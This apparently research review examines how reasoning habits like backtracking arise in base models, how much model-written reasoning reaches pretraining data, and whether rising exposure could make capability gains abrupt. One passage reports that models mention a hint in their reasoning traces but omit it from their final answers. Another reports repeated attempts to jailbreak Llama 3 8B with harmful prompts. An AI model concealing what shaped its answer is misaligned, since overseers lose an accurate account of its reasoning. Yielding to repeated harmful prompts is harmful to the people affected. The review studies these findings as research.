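*Exploration vs Exploitation* defends its random-reward experiments by noting that its training questions do not appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But those questions come partly from AMC and AIME, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorization on both.

Leaks also don't explain why Qwen learns more than Llama from correct rewards. On the new arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never got that far. Something other than memorized answers made Qwen easier to improve, but this experiment does not identify it.

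Leakage of test problems into pretraining data is a bigger problem for results on MATH-500 than on Countdown. MATH problems and their solutions have been online for years. A model that has memorized an answer can give it regardless of the reasoning it writes, and reinforcement learning can raise the score just by making recall more reliable. Countdown puzzles can be newly generated from random numbers, and Qwen2.5-3B solved very few of them before reinforcement learning, so it had no memorized answers to recall.

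The main evidence from Countdown also came from changing Llama's training data, and a leak into Qwen's training data could not have made Llama improve. Qwen's training data might have included worked attempts at such puzzles, but that would itself be exposure to reasoning behaviors. Comparisons between Qwen and Llama on public mathematics tests, including the final one in *OctoThinker*, are harder to trust.

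### Reflection after the first answer

Frequent checking may not be what makes a model accurate. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 answers from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They used another language model to mark each possible final result in an answer. They counted the text between one result and the next as a reflection, and recorded whether the result changed.

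More than 90 percent of reflections left the result unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong result. Text after the first result took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy mainly by improving the first result. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-result accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by only 0.1.

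This definition misses a good deal of backtracking. If a model abandons a failing method for another before reaching any result, both count as part of its first try. The study therefore shows that rechecking a finished answer usually achieves little, but it doesn't show that changing course earlier is useless. Rechecking mattered more on harder problems. When Kang and colleagues used a detector to stop Qwen3-8B after its first result, its accuracy fell by 3 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on AIME 2025.

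Text with more reflection was still better training material. Kang and colleagues took long solutions written by other models and made six training sets of 28 million tokens each, cutting the solutions off after the first answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on each set. The models trained on solutions with six answers scored about 4 points higher on average than those trained on solutions with one, even though their training set covered half as many questions. Almost all of that advantage came from better first answers.

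Increasing the share of solutions that corrected a mistake, from none to all, made no consistent difference. The researchers suspect that reflective text helps because it shows several ways to solve the same problem. If so, such text can help even if the model doesn't learn to correct itself.

### How much backtracking each task needs

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* varied the number of corrections in the worked solutions used to fine-tune models before reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote programs to generate solutions with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Arc-1D asks for the rule that turns one row of cells into another. The last two columns show results for two and three wrong turns on Arc-1D and Countdown, and for five and ten on Sudoku.

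| Task | None | One | Two or five | Three or ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Countdown | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

The smaller Qwen and Llama models also did best with no wrong turns on Arc-1D, one on Countdown and five or more on Sudoku. So backtracking helped a lot on Countdown and Sudoku but slightly hurt performance on Arc-1D. On Countdown, though, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse with three wrong turns than with none.

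Even on Sudoku, fine-tuning on solutions without wrong turns gave some success, whereas reinforcement learning alone never got past the small reward for correct formatting. Some gains were therefore possible without examples of backtracking, but not without some preparation. The smaller Qwen model scored 28.9 percent on Sudoku after fine-tuning on solutions with five wrong turns, but zero with one or ten. Training was therefore also fragile, and the best number of wrong turns may not mean much.

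In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) avoided the effects of earlier pretraining by training very small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, they trained one model on complete searches, including dead ends, and another on only the correct path. They then compared one long search with many short attempts that together used the same amount of computation, counting a puzzle as solved if any of the short attempts was right.

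The model without backtracking did better than the backtracking model on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. On Countdown, the backtracking model had learned to copy an inefficient search program that solved only 57 percent of the training puzzles. The other model needed no more than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve. Making several short attempts was also easier on Countdown, with four numbers to combine, than on Sudoku boards with about 60 empty cells.

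Reinforcement learning improved the results of models that could backtrack, whether they had a little or a lot of computation for each puzzle. Models without backtracking got better at solving a puzzle in one attempt but worse at solving it given many attempts, which is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues found. This is good evidence that exposure to search makes reinforcement learning more productive, because these models had no other pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because the backtracking models also trained on longer solutions and, in Countdown, on more puzzles.

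### Learning to backtrack from the outcome alone

At least in theory, reinforcement learning can also teach a model to backtrack efficiently without examples. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, treats reasoning as finding a path through a graph, where the points are stages of a solution, the connections are possible next steps, and the goal is the correct answer. Some steps lead to dead ends, and the model has to backtrack from them.

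The paper proves that a model fine-tuned only on shortest paths does not learn to backtrack efficiently. Those paths contain no wrong turns, so they give the model no examples of recovering from one. A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to backtrack efficiently when rewarded only for reaching the goal. It also learns which decisions are difficult, so it can devote more computation to them.

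The resulting difference in computation can be exponential. As a simplified example, suppose a path has ten forks and the model chooses correctly at each half the time. If it has to start over after every mistake, it will need about 1,024 attempts on average, but if it can go back one fork and take the other branch, it will need about five corrections.

The theorem is the strongest challenge to the idea that a model must read examples of backtracking first. According to the paper's summary, reinforcement learning produces a backtracking ability "not natively present in the base model". But this ability is *efficient* backtracking. The base model must already be able to move through the graph and sometimes find the goal, because a reward for reaching the goal can teach it only if some of its attempts succeed. In a language model, the equivalent would be the ability to take sensible steps and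 occasionally recover from a bad one, and pretraining would normally have to supply both.

Experiments with real models suggest this starting ability matters. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, reinforcement learning without preparation usually produced reasoning that didn't backtrack, even though backtracking would have helped on some tasks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did backtrack on Countdown, but often by redoing the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake. The researchers think it probably picked up this habit in pretraining.

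The theorem also shows that a base model can learn efficient backtracking from the solutions of a model that learned it through reinforcement learning. The behavior can therefore be learned from either examples or rewards.

Reinforcement learning can therefore help some models that have not read examples of backtracking. But when training is short and only a correct final answer earns a reward, the base model must already use some productive way of working often enough to succeed. Backtracking is an important part of this on Sudoku, but orderly steps are enough on Arc-1D, and writing code helped Qwen2.5-Math. Models usually acquire such habits in pretraining, though fine-tuning can add them later, and rewards for partial progress can make them less necessary.

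## How much model-written reasoning reaches base models

If base models usually pick up their reasoning habits from pretraining text, it matters how much of that text shows reasoning. Language models now write a growing share of pretraining text. Researchers have measured how much of the web is AI-written, but not how much of that text works through a problem or how much of the reasoning remains after developers filter the web for training. Developers also add model-written reasoning on purpose, and the few who publish figures report billions of tokens of it.

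### AI-written pages

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the public web, taken by the nonprofit Common Crawl between January 2021 and July 2026. They used the detector Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) and counted scores of 0.2 or more as signs of AI authorship. In July 2026, 10 percent of pages showed such signs. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35 percent.

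The 35 percent figure is based on far fewer pages, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date in their code. At most about 1,500 of the July pages could count towards it, and dated pages may not be typical. The detector also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were presumably false alarms. It agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96 percent of 62,370 pages, but high agreement is easy to reach when most pages are clearly human.

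Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found a much higher share. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, added a second detector for English, and corrected for both missed AI text and false alarms. They estimate that 24 percent of all pages and 33 percent of English pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They criticize Pew for reporting the raw share that one detector flags, because detectors make different errors on different kinds of page.

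Error correction may not explain the whole threefold gap on English pages. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other boilerplate and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Pew scored the full body text, where boilerplate could dilute the signs of AI.

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
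| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both studies found the least AI text on university and government sites. Pew's figures for these sites are close to the false-alarm rate, and its .gov figure amounts to about five of 669 pages.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled only new websites, specifically English-language sites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025, and tested the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025, roughly 35 percent of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew also reports 35 percent, but the match is partly a coincidence because Pew's figure covers everything dated after ChatGPT's release and comes from a crawl a year later.

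Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. But these are shares of pages, not tokens, and a page can count even if AI only edited it.

### Reasoning within AI-written text

None of the three studies counted pages that work through a problem, and nobody has published a count of reasoning traces in a recent web crawl. A count should be feasible because long traces are distinctive. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 6,023 responses from reasoning models and found an average of 106 words such as "wait" and "but" in each, of which 37 percent, or roughly 39, were "wait". Few other web pages are likely to contain that many. A search for pages with this pattern would miss shorter worked solutions, though, and those may matter just as much for reinforcement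 learning.

Much of the AI-written web is unlikely to contain much reasoning. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how central they are in the web's network of links, and the two least central groups accounted for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021. These groups consist of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, which have little reason to show someone working through a problem and correcting mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues found that checking and backtracking were infrequent even on mathematical web pages.

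People who post a model's solution may post only the final answer, which omits much of what the model wrote before it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models mention a hint given along with a question. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in 93 percent of the reasoning traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and in none of its final answers. Every model in the study mentioned the hint less often in its answers than in its traces.

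A correct, clearly explained final answer may contain no example of someone noticing a mistake. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that models solved more problems when they could look up another model's reasoning traces than when they could look up its final answers, most clearly on the AIME contest. The study tested lookup, not training, but it suggests that traces contain useful material that final answers lack.

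Some developers also hide their models' full reasoning traces or show only a summary, so those traces cannot easily reach the web. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) left out closed models because their full traces were unavailable. *ReasonOps* (2026) lists 12 models whose reasoning its researchers could collect. Nine had open weights, and none came from OpenAI or Google. Long traces on the web are therefore more likely to come from open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen than from the most capable closed models.

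DeepSeek's disclosure about R1-Zero's base model shows that AI answers on web pages do reach pretraining, though those answers were probably tidy solutions.

### What happens to a trace during filtering

A reasoning trace that reaches the web must still pass a developer's filters. Ettinger and colleagues describe the filters for Olmo 3 in enough detail to identify which ones might remove a trace.

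A classifier scores web pages for quality, and the developers then decide how often to repeat the pages at each quality level. In their example, they discard the bottom 40 percent and repeat the top 5 percent seven times. A reasoning trace could therefore appear seven times or not at all, depending on its score. A trace full of restarts might score low because it looks badly written, or high because it contains mathematics. The developers' mix also gives science, mathematics and software far more weight than they have on the web, which would raise the share of any traces on those subjects that weren't discarded.

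To deduplicate the PDF documents, the team looked for pairs that were at least 75 percent similar and removed 2.3 percent of the collection. A similar rule for web pages would remove extra copies of a popular trace but probably keep separate attempts at the same problem, because a model words each attempt differently.

The team also removed mid-training documents that overlapped with benchmark questions. This is a sensible precaution against leaked test problems, but it may also remove many reasoning traces, because people often demonstrate reasoning models on those problems.

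Timing also limited how much model-written reasoning reached Olmo 3. Its collection of mathematical web pages ends in September 2024 and its PDFs end in December 2024, both before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Only a special crawl of scientific and educational sites continued until June 2025, and the team kept the top 2.83 percent of it. Training data from newer crawls could contain many more reasoning traces, but no developer has reported how many its filters keep.

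### Reasoning that developers add on purpose

Developers can add reasoning traces to the training data directly, in addition to any that come from the web. Olmo 3's mid-training mix includes nine sets of what Ettinger and colleagues call "thinking data", totaling 8.3 billion of the 100 billion tokens. Models such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ produced this data.

The figure depends on what counts as reasoning. The same mix contains another 19 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics, including worked problems and web pages that a model rewrote. Counting these tokens would raise the share to more than a quarter.

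About 840 million tokens of the thinking data are meant to teach skills such as evaluation, backtracking and backward chaining. Ettinger and colleagues cite the Countdown study by Gandhi and colleagues as part of the inspiration. However, one task they describe as backtracking starts from an answer and works back to the original problem, which is closer to what that study calls backward chaining.

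The team also tried nine ways of rewriting a set of mathematical traces. The best one improved clarity and formatting but kept all the original thoughts. This is some evidence against cutting a trace down to its solution before training on it.

In a test of an earlier mix, adding thinking and instruction data raised the base model's average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 percent. The team added both kinds of data together, so the test does not isolate the effect of the thinking data. They also compared the models before reinforcement learning.

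The team had 37.6 billion tokens of thinking data available, so supply did not limit how much they used. Adding more would have meant removing other data. A trial mix with more mathematics, code and thinking data, but no question-answering or instruction data, scored 3.5 points higher than the final mix on mathematics but 7.2 points lower on general question answering.

Newer models use similar or larger amounts:

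- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes three versions of mid-training based on Olmo 3's mix. The largest has about 104 billion tokens and includes all of the available data from three of the thinking sets. By Olmo 3's figures, that brings the traces to about 10.4 billion tokens, or 10 percent.
- *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 60 billion tokens of mid-training, with roughly 40 percent of it, or 24 billion tokens, on logic and reasoning. The developers found it critical to tune the ratio of samples with reasoning to samples without.
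- *ZGCM-1* (2026) divides mid-training into three stages with increasingly long documents. Reasoning is a separate category in all three, and its share stays fairly stable.

Reports rarely give such details. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 29 gave the number of pretraining tokens, but only two described the data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. The count of two is uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed about whether a description met that standard. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is more complete, giving a token count for every dataset at each step of its long-document training.

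Deliberately added reasoning traces are a small share of pretraining data. Olmo 3's 8.3 billion tokens of traces make up about 0.14 percent of the roughly 6 trillion tokens it trained on. If a quarter of a 6-trillion-token web collection were AI-written, about one in 180 of those AI-written tokens would have to belong to a reasoning trace to match the amount in Olmo 3's mid-training. Nobody knows whether the real proportion is higher or lower. Token for token, though, the concentrated traces in mid-training probably have more effect than those scattered through web data.

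### Reasoning text in a fifth of pretraining

NVIDIA has tested a much larger dose. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, including mathematics and code. In the other three, reasoning data replaced a fifth of this, or about 200 billion tokens:

- One used a large, diverse set of 336 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, with answers averaging about 550 tokens.
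- One used a small, high-quality set of 1.2 million examples, with long traces averaging more than 10,000 tokens.
- One used both sets combined.

The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the small set of long traces. They applied GRPO to only two, the one without reasoning data and the one with both sets. The table shows average scores. The later scores all come from the same eight tests of mathematics, science and code, but the scores after pretraining come from different, generally easier tests, so the two are not comparable.

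| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Small set of long traces | 55.0% | 43.4% | – |
| Large, diverse set | 64.1% | 53.0% | – |
| Both | 64.1% | 56.9% | 56.7% |

Adding reasoning data to pretraining produced a better final model. The large set helped much more than the small set of long traces, which Akter and colleagues attribute to the large set's diversity and scale. Repetition may also have played a part, because the small set has more than 12 billion tokens, and filling a fifth of pretraining with it would have taken up to about 17 passes.

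Most of the benefit therefore came from fairly short worked answers. This fits the mid-training results for Llama, where working in steps seemed to matter more than backtracking. Adding long traces to the large set did not change the average score after pretraining, but the model scored about 4 points higher after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect. But the fine-tuning used the same long traces, so the gain may partly come from training on them a second time.

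They also doubled the fine-tuning data for the model without reasoning data in pretraining, to see if it could catch up. On another average, which includes instruction following, it reached 34.0 percent, still below the 37.3 percent of the model pretrained on long traces alone. They conclude that later training cannot fully replace early exposure. But a round of fine-tuning used 4.8 million samples, or about 48 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Even twice that is less than half of the reasoning data in the other models' pretraining, so the model might have caught up if it had been given more fine-tuning data.

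During reinforcement learning, the gap between the models pretrained with and without reasoning data narrowed slightly on the eight tests, from 20.8 to 18.7 points, although Akter and colleagues write that it keeps widening. Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points to the model pretrained without reasoning data and barely changed the other's score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early reasoning data improves a model, but not that it increases the gain from reinforcement learning. The setup may have left little room for a larger gain, because reinforcement learning made only one pass over its problems and limited the prompt and answer together to 8,192 tokens, less than the average length of the traces the models had just learned to imitate.

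## Whether more reasoning text could make capability jumps abrupt

Developers are adding model-written reasoning to their training data, and AI writes a growing share of the web. Even if exposure to reasoning rises slowly, a sudden improvement could follow. The argument has four steps:

1. Each generation of base models trains on more reasoning text than the one before.
2. The extra text makes useful reasoning behaviors more common in the base model's answers.
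3. A reinforcement learning run of fixed size pays off only if a behavior starts above a certain rate.
4. A new generation can therefore cross that rate and improve abruptly, although its training text changed only a little.

Experiments on small models partly support the second and third steps, but nobody has shown that the whole chain explains a jump in capability from one model release to the next.

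### How fast exposure is growing

The web alone is unlikely to multiply exposure to reasoning quickly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of pages contain AI text and that the share rises by about 8 points a year. At that pace the share would take three years to double, and it could double only about twice before reaching 100 percent. Exposure could grow faster if reasoning also became more common within AI text.

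Developers can quickly raise the share of reasoning text in pretraining data. Reasoning traces made up about 0.14 percent of Olmo 3's training text, whereas Akter and colleagues used reasoning data for a fifth of pretraining. That is a difference of about seven doublings, although the larger figure includes many short worked answers. If a developer made such a change in one model generation, capabilities might improve abruptly, but the training data would have changed abruptly too.

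*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of base models from before and after reasoning models appeared. It reports how often models write "wait" when solving MATH-500 problems.

| Base model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | under 0.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after pretraining | 0.04 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after mid-training | 4.03 |
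| SmolLM3-3B | 4.18 |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.93 |

Olmo 3 hardly used the word after trillions of tokens of pretraining, but used it a hundred times as often after 100 billion tokens of mid-training that included reasoning traces. Its developers' choices therefore affected how often it used the word far more than its web pages did. But most of those pages date from before DeepSeek-R1, so Olmo 3's results don't show what effect newer crawls would have. The Qwen3.5 count doesn't show this either, because the word could have come from newer web pages or from traces that Alibaba added.

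### Whether a higher starting rate leads to larger gains

The clearest cases of a minimum starting rate come from narrow tasks and small models: a film line in models of up to 8 billion parameters, digit puzzles in models under 2 billion, and word problems in models of 100 million. Kou and colleagues' results, from models of up to 32 billion parameters, fit the argument less well.

In 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of those runs, the model still hardly ever wrote the word after training, and other openings such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it. A model can reconsider a step without these phrases, but large gains do not require this visible form of reflection.

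The remaining run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in about 434,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often, mostly to correct itself. The same recipe barely raised the rate in Qwen3-14B-Base. Growth from a very low starting rate is therefore unlikely but possible.

A high starting rate does not guarantee that a behavior will grow during reinforcement learning either. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces full of "Wait", which raised the model's use of the word to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. Exposure can make a behavior common, but the behavior lasts through reinforcement learning only if it helps earn reward under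 the training recipe used.

### One task that crosses a threshold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model solves a certain task in 0.01 percent of attempts, that this rate doubles with each model generation, and that the developer's reinforcement learning budget is large enough only if the rate is at least 1 percent.

| Generation | Starting rate | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts | Pass@128 | Does reinforcement learning pay off? |
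|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01% | 1 | 1% | No |
| After 2 doublings | 0.04% | 4 | 5% | No |
| After 4 doublings | 0.16% | 16 | 19% | No |
| After 6 doublings | 0.64% | 64 | 56% | No |
| After 7 doublings | 1.28% | 128 | 81% | Yes |

Someone who looked only at scores after reinforcement learning would see no improvement for six generations and then a sudden jump, even though the base model had improved by the same factor each generation.

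The success rate can double without doubling the amount of reasoning text. On a 20-step task where one mistake makes the answer wrong, each doubling requires only a 3.5 percent relative improvement in per-step accuracy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that errors in real models accumulate multiplicatively this way.

The calculation assumes a sharp cutoff, which real training runs don't have.

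### A hundred tasks with different starting rates

Suppose 100 tasks have starting rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 percent to 1 percent. The highest rate is 10,000 times the lowest, or about 13.3 doublings, so if rates double each generation, about 7.5 tasks cross the 1 percent threshold per generation. If reinforcement learning then raises each of those tasks from almost nothing to 90 percent, the average score rises smoothly, by about 7 points per generation, even though each task's score jumps.

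More generally, if the highest rate is r times the lowest, the number of tasks that cross per doubling is

100 × log 2 / log r.

About 15 tasks cross at a time with r = 100, and about 30 with r = 10. The score on a benchmark can therefore jump if its tasks are nearly equally hard for the model, even if they have nothing else in common.

Real success rates vary widely. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied 128 mathematics problems and found that many had very low success rates, with a long tail towards zero. With more attempts, the average success rate over all problems improves much more slowly than the rate on any single problem, because the hardest problems take many more attempts to solve.

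Llama 3 8B was an exception in the same study. When researchers repeatedly tried to get it to answer harmful prompts, the average success rate rose unusually fast with the number of attempts. This model had no long tail of prompts that almost never worked. The study varied the number of attempts, not the training text, but it shows how the spread of difficulty determines how quickly an average changes.

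### When many tasks depend on one behavior

A broad jump is more likely if many tasks depend on the same behavior. Suppose 40 of the 100 tasks depend on one behavior that has just reached 0.64 percent. The next doubling moves those 40 past the threshold together, along with four or five of the others, and the average rises by about 40 points.

The best evidence for such a shared behavior comes from changing how a model begins its answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B start every answer with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its MATH-500 score rose from 42 to 78 percent without further training, slightly above the 75 percent scored by the version trained with reinforcement learning. The same opening raised scores on all five of their mathematics and programming tests, by factors of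 1.4 to 1.9.

Wang and colleagues' own reinforcement learning run raised the probability of this opening from 14 to 65 percent. After the first two tokens, the trained model and the base model mostly predicted the same text. Much of the improvement on many problems therefore came from one change in how the model started its answers.

They also traced the opening to the training data. "Okay" begins 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mix and trained the model again from the same checkpoint. Starting an answer with "Chicken" gave a score of 2.4 percent after training on the original text and 37.2 percent after training on the altered text.

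The edit also cut the probability that the model would open with "Okay" from about 15 percent to 0.00005 percent, but the model could still reason when the researchers supplied that word. So a model can keep an ability but almost never begin the kind of answer that uses it. If a model could start reasoning only from one opening, a modest increase in that opening's probability could let it solve many kinds of tasks at once.

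In the unedited Olmo 3, however, the useful opening was already common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it from the start. The best opening for Qwen3-14B improved its mathematics but not its programming, so the effect was also not universal.

Changes to pretraining text can likewise have broad but uneven effects. Akter and colleagues pretrained one model with reasoning data and another without it. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the first model scored higher on all eight tests. Its lead was 33 points on AIME 2024, 32 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and less than 4 on GPQA-Diamond. If the lack of one shared behavior were the only obstacle, the leads should have been more similar, though differences in the tests' difficulty and the knowledge they require would also affect them.

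### Reasons to expect gradual gains

Developers can supply a missing behavior themselves instead of waiting for the web to supply it. A thousand worked puzzles were enough to prepare Llama for Countdown, and the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this kind of preparation as a main purpose of mid-training. It argues that ordinary web text shows too little "agentic" behavior, in which a model acts over many steps to reach a goal. Developers therefore add examples of similar behavior until the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. They could add these examples as soon as a run stalls, long before the seventh doubling.

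Leading models have probably already passed the threshold for common behaviors. Kou and colleagues found that post-training raised Qwen3-8B from 66.5 to 84.9 percent on MATH-500, but raised the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which started above that level, only from 88.1 to 92.1 percent. The comparison is rough, since the two models differ in many ways and the test leaves little room for improvement above 90 percent, but it suggests that some of the benefit of newer training data appears in the base model, where developers can see it before they start reinforcement learning.

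Changes in the training method can also lower the threshold. Song and colleagues use an update called MaxRL, which gives more weight to a correct answer when few of the sampled answers are correct. For a problem with success rate p and N samples, its average weight is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

whereas plain policy gradient gives it a weight of p. With 16 samples and a success rate of 0.1 percent, the weights are about 1.6 and 0.1 percent. In the simple one-behavior calculation, MaxRL's update is then about 16 times as strong as plain policy gradient's and four times as strong as GRPO's at the same learning rate. A fourfold advantage is worth two doublings of exposure.

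A larger budget works in a similar way, but it can produce a jump even if the training text stays the same. In the hundred-task illustration, a run ten times longer would lower the threshold from 1 to 0.1 percent and bring 25 more tasks within reach in a single generation.

### Reasons to expect a jump

New kinds of task may still lie below the threshold. *What Broke & Why* describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. By step 146 the run was stable, but only about 5 percent of rollouts passed any test and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Each attempt involved about ten commands, and the final reward did not show which ones mattered. There were also only about 280 problems, so both too few successes and too little variety may have held the model back.

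Much stronger models can already fix many such bugs, but the same obstacle could return on tasks that take days. Longer tasks give models more chances to make mistakes, and the web contains few complete records of people doing them. If several kinds of long task require a model to notice that a plan has failed and make a new one, doing this more often could improve its performance on all of them at once.

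Ordinary tests can also miss how ready a base model is to improve. For example, adding two fixed tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's score from 42 to 78 percent, and in mid-training experiments, other gains appeared only after reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore be surprised by an improvement even though the model had been getting closer to it for some time.

A smooth range of difficulty might make the differences between model generations sharper. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* presents a theory in which mastering each level of difficulty helps a model learn the next. A base model too weak to learn the easiest problems within its budget would never start this sequence, while a slightly better one might get through most of it. This is an extrapolation from the theory, and nobody has tested it across model generations.

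### The arrival of reasoning models as a precedent

AI capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. On three of them, the data best fit a one-time jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

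Some of the jump happened without any change to the base model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, started from the same base model. Epoch AI scores them at 133.1 and 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. After September 2024, the leading models gained about 14 points per year, so the 6.6-point difference equals almost half a year of progress at that rate.

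This fits the idea that base models could already benefit from the right training before they received it, but it does not show that more reasoning text had made this possible. At about the same time, developers also began to use more computation for each answer and much more reinforcement learning.

The timing is uncertain too. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of faster growth in that length to February or March 2024, about half a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

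From September 2024 until at least June 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose roughly in a straight line. This is some evidence against further broad jumps in that period, though an average over many benchmarks could hide sudden gains on particular tasks.

### Tests that could settle the question

It is useful to measure pass@k with a much larger k than usual. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a base model failed some tasks in all 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning made 22.6 percent of them solvable, and the average success rate on those tasks rose to 60 percent. The base model may already have had a small chance of solving them, because 128 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. In the one-task illustration, the model would initially need about 10,000 attempts for one expected success, but repeating the test each generation would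 show that the threshold was getting closer.

Developers may not need so many attempts on every task. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the success rates across a set of problems, including the number of problems with no successes, to estimate how the average success rate will grow when more attempts are allowed. On simulated data, this matched the standard method's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. A similar curve could show whether many tasks are just below the threshold, which would suggest a jump, or spread far below it, which would suggest gradual gains.

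In the experiments reported in *The Coverage Principle*, pretraining loss predicted pass@N about as well as coverage did for small N, but less well for large N.

Short reinforcement learning runs on a series of checkpoints would test readiness more directly. Earlier studies have done this, but usually with one training budget and a few tasks. A better test would track about a hundred tasks separately, repeat each run with several random seeds, and use at least two run lengths. If doubling the run length roughly halves the starting success rate at which a task begins to improve rapidly, the threshold depends mostly on the training budget. If longer runs make no difference, the weaker checkpoints lack something that more training of the same kind can't provide. The results would also show whether tasks begin to improve rapidly at the same time or one by one.

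Only paired corpora can show whether reasoning text is the cause. Akter and colleagues came close to such a test, but they applied reinforcement learning at only two levels of exposure, and only after fine-tuning. A full test of the argument would need several levels in between, with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

A version that takes less compute could adapt the word-replacement experiment by Wang and colleagues. They kept the checkpoint, data order and random seed fixed, and 10 billion tokens were enough to see an effect that also appeared with 100 billion. The new experiment would replace different fractions of the reasoning traces with other text on the same subjects. It would measure the effect of concentrated traces, though, which may differ from the effect of the same text scattered across the web.

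A developer could test the web itself by pretraining one model on pages from before September 2024, another on pages from 2026, and a third on the 2026 pages with model-written reasoning removed. The third model is needed because the web has also changed in other ways. Any pages added to replace the removed text would have to come from similar sites, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites and 11.6 percent of pages from the most connected.

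If the argument for abrupt gains is right, reinforcement learning should do little at low levels of exposure, then start to work on many tasks between one level and the next. If gains grow steadily with exposure, or different tasks begin to improve at different levels, slow growth in the amount of reasoning text should lead to fairly smooth progress overall.
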